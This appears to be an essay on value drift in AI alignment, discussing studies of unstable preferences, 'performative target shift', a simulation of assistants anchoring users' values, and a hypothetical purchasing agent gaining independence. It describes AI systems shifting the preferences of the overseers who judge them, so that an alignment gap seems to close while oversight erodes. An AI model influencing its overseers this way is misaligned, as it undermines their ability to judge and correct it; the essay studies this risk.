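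The researchers trained models to predict people's choices and found that the error rate was 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and way of deciding were both unstable. They then ask whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some average. Their answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. They acknowledge that choice data alone reveal little about why people changed.

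Random noise in individual answers cannot easily explain a shared drift, though. Suppose 70% of a large group really favour patient A, and everybody gives the opposite of their real answer one time in ten. About 66% will choose A in both the first session and the last (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Random changes mostly cancel out, so the purchasing team's steady rise from 30 to 55 must have some common cause. That cause could still be arbitrary. If longer queues made everybody equally tired, all the scores could rise together without anybody reconsidering anything.

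A company could look for such causes with a version of the kidney study, asking overseers to judge the same supplier case at the start and end of a shift, and again after a day without a queue. If the rise disappears when they are rested, fatigue probably caused it. If it remains, the company has ruled out fatigue but still does not know whether the overseers have good reasons.

### When the agent moves the target

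Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for AI changing the preferences by which people judge it. The concept builds on performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the thing it predicts. He cites Carroll and colleagues (2024) for the point about preferences.

Suppose the purchasing agent's independence scores 60 in the first year, while its overseers accept a score of 30. The company measures alignment by the gap, which is 30 points. Five years later the agent scores 58 and the overseers accept 55, so the gap is 3. The company can report that it has closed nine-tenths of the gap, but 25 of the 27 points came from the overseers accepting more independence. The company has to record both numbers to find this out.

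Großmann argues that people should judge alignment against a target they fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what somebody could have known at the time. Otherwise they can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. It would have seemed aligned by the standards of 2000, but if transformers later did severe harm, people could relabel the system as misaligned. The same rule would protect the purchasing team's first-year overseers from being judged in hindsight, since their 30 may have been right for an agent with no record. But a target fixed in advance also preserves any mistakes people made when they set it.

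### Old errors and new ones

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind studied the downsides of holding on to old values. In their simulation, each person has a set of values and a personal assistant that keeps its own picture of them. People learn from experience, which draws them towards the values that best suit present conditions. The assistant pulls them back towards its picture, which may be out of date.

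If conditions change steadily, people end up a fixed distance behind. Leaving out random variation and differences between neighbours, the model's rules give this distance as:

Lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Here v is how far the best-suited values move each year, and w is the share of the remaining distance that people would make up each year through experience. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person. With invented values of 1 point for v and 0.2 for w, people without an assistant stay 5 points behind the best-suited values. With an assistant whose pull is 0.4, they stay 25 points behind if it updates slowly (λ = 0.1) and 7.5 points behind if it updates quickly (λ = 0.8). If it never updates, they fall steadily further behind.

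The quick assistant's picture of its user's values is only 1.25 points from the actual values, so a company that compared the two would find very little wrong. But in the model, people use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, whether or not those values suit the world. The researchers call the result a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant drift away from the world around them together.

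The model assumes that a best-suited set of values exists and defines it as the one that benefits people most under current conditions. That assumption settles the question on which the three answers disagree. The paper doesn't claim that these values are ethically right, and it says that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. Its result therefore matters most if the right values depend on circumstances. If forced sterilisation is wrong in all circumstances, an assistant that kept people believing so through the 1920s would have helped them.

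Trying to stop drift altogether could also require great sacrifices. According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson worries that it would require a "quiet civilization" that gives up settling other stars for a billion years. He has also accused people who warn about AI of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of that criticism unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Anchors raise the same discomfort, because choosing a reference year gives one generation's opinions special standing.

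The purchasing company does not have to settle such large questions to compare the two risks. Suppose that keeping its first-year limits would waste £20,000 a year on needless approvals if the higher score is justified, and that loosening them to match the new score would lose £100,000 a year in bad orders if it isn't. A manager who is 70% sure that the higher score is justified should expect the old limits to waste £14,000 a year and the looser ones to lose £30,000, so the company should keep the old limits. At 90%, the figures are £18,000 and £10,000, so it should loosen them. The two expected losses are equal at about 83%.

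The manager's confidence may have drifted along with everything else. If five years of working near agents have raised it from 70% to 90% without new evidence, the calculation gives the wrong answer even though every step is correct. The company could reduce this risk by basing that confidence on something it can check, such as the agent's error rate on inspected orders. It should also ask how easily it could undo each choice. It can lower a spending limit again next month, but the power to change the oversight rules might be hard to take back, which is a reason to require much more than 83% confidence before granting it.

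Delaying a change also harms people. Keeping the old standard in the 1930s harmed the wives who could not get work, but not most of the people who defended it. A company that used its anchor as a fixed rule could cause the same kind of harm. If it used a large drift only as a reason to reopen the question, it would have to hear the objections to the new standard and also learn whom the old one had harmed.
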